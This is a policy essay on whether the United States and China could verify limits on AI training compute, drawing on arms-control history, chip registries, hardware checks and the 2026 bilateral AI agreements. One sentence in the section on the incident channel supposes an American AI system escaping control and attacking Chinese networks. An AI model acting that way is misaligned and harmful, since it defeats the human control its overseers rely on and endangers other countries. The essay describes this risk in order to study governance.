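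Talks on freezing long-range missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. The two research teams, which share an author, also explain this change differently. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the satellites could already find Soviet launch sites in 1962, but their operators could not tell whether a site was for warheads or spacecraft. By the 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets stood on open launch pads. Both developments probably helped. For AI, the first suggests getting better at watching data centres, and the second suggests making military computing look different from civilian computing.

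Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that ambiguity may help, because a government caught cheating is more likely to back down if it can avoid public humiliation by pretending that its programme was always peaceful.

### How do AI chips compare?

Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their study because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They expected most excluded components to fall in the worst category, but thought this would prove little, since countries had less to gain from limiting them. Countries may have more to gain from limiting AI chips, because so much of what AI can do depends on them. The conditions that mattered in the earlier cases can be applied to these chips.

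Military use is harder to recognise in AI chips than it was in battleships. The same H200 can serve civilian or military purposes, whereas a battleship had guns and armour that no merchant ship carried.

A battleship takes years to build, but a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a military model within hours, which would leave a rival little time to notice and respond.

Banks, laboratories, shops and intelligence agencies all use AI chips, often by renting time in the same data centres, so an inspector who read the code running on the chips could learn far more than whether a government was keeping its promise. Counting the chips would reveal much less, but it would still show how much computing power a country had and where.

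A large data centre is about as hard to hide from outside observers as a battleship under construction, and Epoch AI has estimated the compute at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Smaller stocks of chips are much harder to count, so Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China has a wide range.

The value of cheating on a limit depends on how much a small number of chips can do. A hidden stock of 10,000 H200 chips would barely change China's total compute, so it might matter as little as a few extra tons on a battleship. But if a breakthrough let a small number of chips produce a decisive system, even a small violation could be dangerous.

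Two governments could limit all AI chips so that they would not have to tell military uses from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but the economic cost might have been too high. A ban on AI chips would have the same drawback. A limit on only the largest data centres would be more like the battleship treaty than the biological weapons ban. It would cost less than a ban on all AI chips and would cover the sites that are easiest to see, though a developer might be able to get around it by linking several smaller data centres.

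### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from the nuclear treaties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency to monitor the development of the most advanced AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that followed its rules could import the best chips. The comparison works well for supply, because fewer companies make AI chips and their inputs than make nuclear-related goods. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

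In an essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe say instead that AI lacks such choke points, citing DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. The two claims differ because one is about chips and the other is about models. Advanced chips have few suppliers, but anyone with enough hardware can copy and run a model once a company has released it.

Nuclear inspections were also easier to accept because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not expect the inspections to expose wider military weaknesses. They also thought Moscow would be less tempted to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

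A nuclear limit can also stay the same for decades. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and better computers have not made that amount much smaller. But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a safe limit on chips could become too loose within a few years.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring digital marks or separate hardware. They think it could work only if no member could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating, and if the rules did not expose company secrets. Even then, an army could hide a military system by leaving off the mark, so members would still have to inspect unmarked systems.

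The largest difference is in the rivals' positions. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and exported nuclear technology, so they could agree to restrict other countries. The United States and its partners control most of the supply of AI chips, and China is the main country they restrict. A non-proliferation treaty for chips would put China closer to West Germany's position than to the Soviet Union's. China might accept inspections in return for a secure supply of chips, but Washington would then have to sell China the computing power that US controls are meant to withhold.

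The Cold War precedent fits finished models better than chips. American and Chinese companies can both supply powerful models to the rest of the world, and both governments would lose if terrorists used one to make a biological weapon. Each government could also fear that if it held back a dangerous model, a company in the other country would release a similar one and win the customers. The nuclear exporters faced much the same problem when they met in London. But they could refuse further fuel or equipment to a buyer that broke the rules, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

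## Could limits on AI hardware bind both countries?

A joint limit on AI models would have to apply during training, before the models are released. Chips are the easiest training input to control because someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power each one. Code and data cost almost nothing to copy, and engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), an engineering survey, explains why so many proposals start with chips. Governments can detect large amounts of compute because data centres use so much electricity. They can also withhold compute by stopping sales and measure it by counting operations. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced processors. A limit could also leave most electronics unaffected, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the best AI chips.

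The argument holds only while the most capable models need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield expected in 2024 that a single training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling hardware would be much weaker if larger runs stopped producing better models or if developers could spread a run over many small sites.

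### How a joint limit could work

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer in either country would use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Each government would start by declaring its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Every chip would get a unique number at the factory, and until it was scrapped, its owner would notify a shared registry whenever it was sold or moved. Inspectors could compare the registry with the factories' output and with the chips they found in data centres. If many chips were missing, they might be at a secret site.

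The cap itself is a matter of arithmetic. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If developers get 40 per cent of that speed in practice, reaching the cap would take:

| H200s in one training run | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| 660,000 | 6 weeks |

A hidden stock of 10,000 chips would therefore be tolerable at first, but one of 100,000 would not. The last row is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though those chips are not all in one place.

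The two countries would disagree about what to cap. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly eight times as much compute as China. An equal cap on total compute would force the United States to switch off most of its chips, while a freeze on each country's total would require China to accept having less. A cap on each training run would be easier for both to accept, because both could train models of the same size while the United States trained more of them and served more customers. But it would still restrict one country more, whichever could otherwise exceed the cap by more.

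Laws already use thresholds of this kind, but they don't stop anyone from training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above a higher threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules rely on the developers' own figures, and that no government has built an independent way to check them.

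A government could cheat by misusing declared chips or by building an undeclared site. Random sampling works well against misuse. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The chips would also have to store evidence of what they had computed. In a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari describes, each chip would regularly take a snapshot of the model it was training and store a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that can't be used to reconstruct the model. When inspectors picked a chip, the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced the fingerprint. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of that run, on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether the fingerprints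 matched.

Inspectors can't find an unlisted site by sampling the listed ones. They would have to rely on gaps in the registry, satellite images, and signs of heat and power use. Including cooling, 100,000 H200s draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone monitoring the electricity grid. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

### Which checks exist today?

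Ansari rated 20 methods by how close each is to use. The table lists the main ones. Methods in the third row are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

| Readiness | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, power meters, cloud companies' billing records, export controls | They can miss undeclared sites |
| Near term | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers | Customers can split their work between providers |
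| Needs research and development | On-chip meters, proof of what a chip has trained, off-switches | Nobody has shown that they can resist a government |
| Speculative | Approval keys shared between governments, built-in limits on linking chips | Basic design questions remain open |

Current methods are good at finding large data centres but poor at showing what happens inside them. Power readings alone can't be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses power, network traffic and memory use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it in those tests.

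Location checks are the most advanced of the methods that use the chip itself. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip in that time, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the signal, so faking a nearby location would require extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a device closer to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with a few dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

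A meter that enforced the cap would be much harder to build. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance of computation. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it runs out, the circuits stop the chip until the owner gets a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, so they would fit easily. Existing chips count their operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify the counts.

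Another design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. It could certify that a run stayed below the cap without revealing the model or the data. The risk that inspections would reveal too many other secrets blocked many Cold War agreements, and this design would reduce that risk. But the second processor might slow the chip down, and companies have a poor record of securing such systems. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version, for example. The H100's version could protect work on one chip but not a run spread over thousands.

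Time may be the greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began today, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be able to make advanced chips without foreign machines, in which case Washington could no longer require the features as a condition of supply.

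Ansari suggests that a treaty needs only chips that show when someone has tampered with them, a lower standard than chips that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals that a plant operator can break but can't easily restore. This standard is sensible for chips that inspectors can visit, but it doesn't help with chips at secret sites, where no inspector would see the broken seal.

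### Chips in return for verified safety

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reward countries that accept checks with access to chips. An International AI Agency would set safety rules for the largest training runs and monitor whether countries followed them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem.

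Belfield would build this up in four phases, starting from the American export controls:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip an identity number and record it in a registry.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for a chip until it passes to the next, and auditors make random visits.
3. New chips come with security features, which might include location checks and remote shutdown.
4. Members stop selling large quantities of chips to countries outside the safety regime.

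The early phases need little cooperation. Belfield thought a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The penalty, losing access to new chips, also needs no military threat. A penalized country would keep its old chips, but they would soon fall behind because each new generation is so much better.

Belfield considers three objections. The first is that the agreement would encourage smuggling and push countries to make their own chips. Belfield replies that the existing controls already do both. The second is that it would be unfair to allow only some countries to have the best chips. Many governments have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belfield accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent the agreement. The third is that China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield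 notes that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the 2024 controls did not.

Events have weakened parts of this defence. In 2024 Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Washington has also licensed H200s for China without asking for anything like a safety inspection, so Beijing can already get part of what it would gain by accepting inspections.

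China's own import limits are a larger problem for the plan, because access to chips can't reward a government that doesn't want them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s as China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies wanted more than Beijing allowed, so the lack of orders reflects government policy more than demand. Nvidia's newer chips would be a better reward, but they would also bring the dependence that worries Beijing.

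Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gains 5 from access to the best chips, loses 4 from depending on them, and loses 2 from the secrecy it gives up to inspections. China would be 1 worse off and would refuse. If the agreement made a sudden cut-off less likely and reduced the loss from dependence to 2, China would gain 1 and might join. A rule that Washington could stop supplies only after the agency had found a violation might reduce the loss this much, provided Beijing believed that Washington would follow it.

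Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely at first than one that included China. The obstacles were the general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to the export controls and American fears of spying. An agreement without China would be a more organised version of the present controls. It would limit what China could buy, and its safety rules would bind American developers, but China would not have agreed to it.

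### Who would trust the chip's report?

In 2025, Chinese regulators suspected Nvidia of hiding tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Several plans for verifying a treaty would openly require those functions. China would have little reason to accept a chip as a neutral way to verify compliance if it sent data to its American designers or they could switch it off.

Designers could address this by leaving out the off-switch, so that the chip only counted and reported. They could also publish the security processor's design for Chinese engineers to study, and some proposals already use open-source designs for this reason. If there had to be an off-switch, using it could require approval from a majority of a group of governments.

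These answers help, but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check, both sides would have to take apart randomly chosen chips, and a group of auditing researchers that Ansari cites considers such checks not yet feasible. Shared approval has no prototype yet and no settled rule for what happens when a government fails to answer. It is also politically difficult, because neither the United States nor China could be punished if each had a veto, and both would fight over who belonged to the group if a majority could decide.

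Washington would face the same problem with Chinese chips. A joint limit would have to cover Huawei's processors, and American officials would be unlikely to trust a Huawei chip to report whether Huawei had kept the rules. So the older methods may suit rivals better than the more advanced ones, because each side can measure power use with its own meters, count chips with its own inspectors and take its own satellite pictures without trusting a device the other side built.

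### What would a cap miss?

None of Belfield's six companies is Chinese, because China made few advanced chips in 2024. Huawei's output is still small beside Nvidia's, so a cap that left Huawei out today would miss little of the world's total. But if one developer could use all the chips Huawei now makes in a year together, it could exceed the cap in the example in about five weeks. A joint limit would therefore need inspectors at SMIC and Huawei as well as at Nvidia's suppliers.

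New security features would not affect the chips already in use, none of which has a meter that could enforce a treaty. A registry can still record these chips, but its initial list would depend on what owners chose to declare. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing, since declaring one means admitting to a crime. An amnesty might persuade some owners to declare them.

Better algorithms make any fixed cap on compute less effective. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁷ operations with an eighth as many. The hidden stock of 10,000 chips, which would have needed almost eight years to train such a model, could then match it in about one. The governments could lower the cap each year to keep up, but each cut would affect more companies and restart the argument over who was giving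 up more.

A developer can also stay below the cap and still get a better model. Ansari lists several ways to do this:

- take a finished model and improve it in a second, smaller run;
- train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which is called distillation;
- train a small model under the limit and enlarge it afterwards;
- let the finished model spend longer working on each answer.

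A cap on all the training behind a model would deal with some of these problems, though inspectors would have to know which older models the developer had used. Limiting how long a model may work on an answer would restrict ordinary use as well as training.

Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the method makes limits on linking chips together less promising. A country might also use it to replace one visible data centre with twenty that attract no attention.

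A cap could still be worth having if it slowed the largest training runs for a few years. A country that cheated would have to rely on scattered chips, older models and extra engineering, each of which adds delay. The cap's value depends largely on whether that delay is longer than the time the other country would need to notice and respond.

### Restraint when the checks are imperfect

The political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with assurance and resilience. A cap on training would be one form of restraint, and chip registries and inspections could provide assurance. Resilience matters because restraint and assurance may both fail. For example, a country that has protected its power grid and nuclear command systems has less to fear from a rival's secret project.

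Resilience can make up for weak inspections. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a successful secret programme was worth 40 to the cheater, and the other side needed a 62.5 per cent chance of detecting it to deter cheating. If better defences reduced that value to 25 and nothing else changed, the expected net gain from cheating would fall from 7 to 4 (0.2 × 25 − 1). A 25 per cent chance of detection would then be enough. The deal would end with a probability of 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the cheater would lose 10 if it did, so the expected loss would also be 4. Governments might reach 25 per cent with methods they could use now, but 62.5 per cent might require chips that nobody has built.

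The weakness of Mazarr's approach is that resilience takes years to build, and neither government can be sure which defences an advanced AI system would get around. Both countries would also have to begin restraint before either had much assurance, when each would find it easiest to suspect the other of cheating.

### What have the two governments agreed?

None of the agreements that the United States and China reached in 2026 limits hardware. Only one of them restricts what either government may do with AI:

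| Agreement | What it does so far |
|---|---|
| AI Dialogue, September | Opens talks |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Lets each government warn the other |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Nothing until the governments define them |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Restricts both armed forces in principle, with no published definition or check |

China and the United States published almost identical texts in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for incidents. The White House used the same words, except for "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the two armed forces also agreed to finish a memorandum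 on crisis communication (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

A channel can prevent a war that neither side wants. For example, an American AI system might escape control and attack Chinese networks, and Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. But the channel works only if officials use it quickly and the other side believes them. Two months after the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

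Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later lead to shared rules, since two governments can't enforce the same safety standard until they measure safety the same way. However, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

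After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In September he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The November remark goes slightly further, but undefined guardrails don't require either country to change anything.

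The military pledge has more content. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first promise without breaking the second. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. An outsider also can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or approved it without considering it.

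Even so, both governments have reasons to keep the pledge without inspections. No leader wants software to start a war on its own, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government would be tempted to break the pledge in a fast-moving conflict if one side's automated weapons reacted sooner than the other side's officers could. Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories should keep their lead, so he saw no contradiction between racing and agreeing on one limit.

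### What does Beijing say it wants?

According to China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that AI should remain "always under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its abuse (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). That is a stronger public position than Trump's, but it doesn't commit China to a numerical limit that an inspector could check.

Beijing wants the United States to lift its chip restrictions. Its official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention them, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne. Before the September summit, state media and analysts in China said that the United States had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). An official who believed that would probably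 see a cap on training as another attempt to hold China back, even though the United States has more compute to give up.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. He was talking about trade, but the same caution would be a reason to start a hardware agreement with small, matching disclosures. Each country might declare its ten largest data centres and let the other compare the list with satellite images. Both already know roughly where the other's sites are, so neither would give away much, and a false declaration would be easy to notice.

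### The proposals to pace AI development

Much of the pressure for a limit comes from inside the American industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. The letter sets no limit itself, but it asks for work on these tools before governments agree on one, which makes sense if the most useful tools are years away.

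In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

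Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep out competitors. The criticism has some merit, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a smaller one. But the waiting period would mainly affect companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic. A self-interested motive also wouldn't show that the rules were bad, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show that the sales are harmful.

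If Congress passed such a law, it would limit American developers but not Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going and the Americans made no other use of the time. China could prevent that loss by imposing the same wait. Washington would then have to find out whether Chinese companies were waiting, and a chip registry would be little help because the rule concerns what a model is used for, and the chips would be running either way. Inspectors would need access to the companies themselves, as Amodei's evaluators would in the United States, and neither government has offered the other such access.
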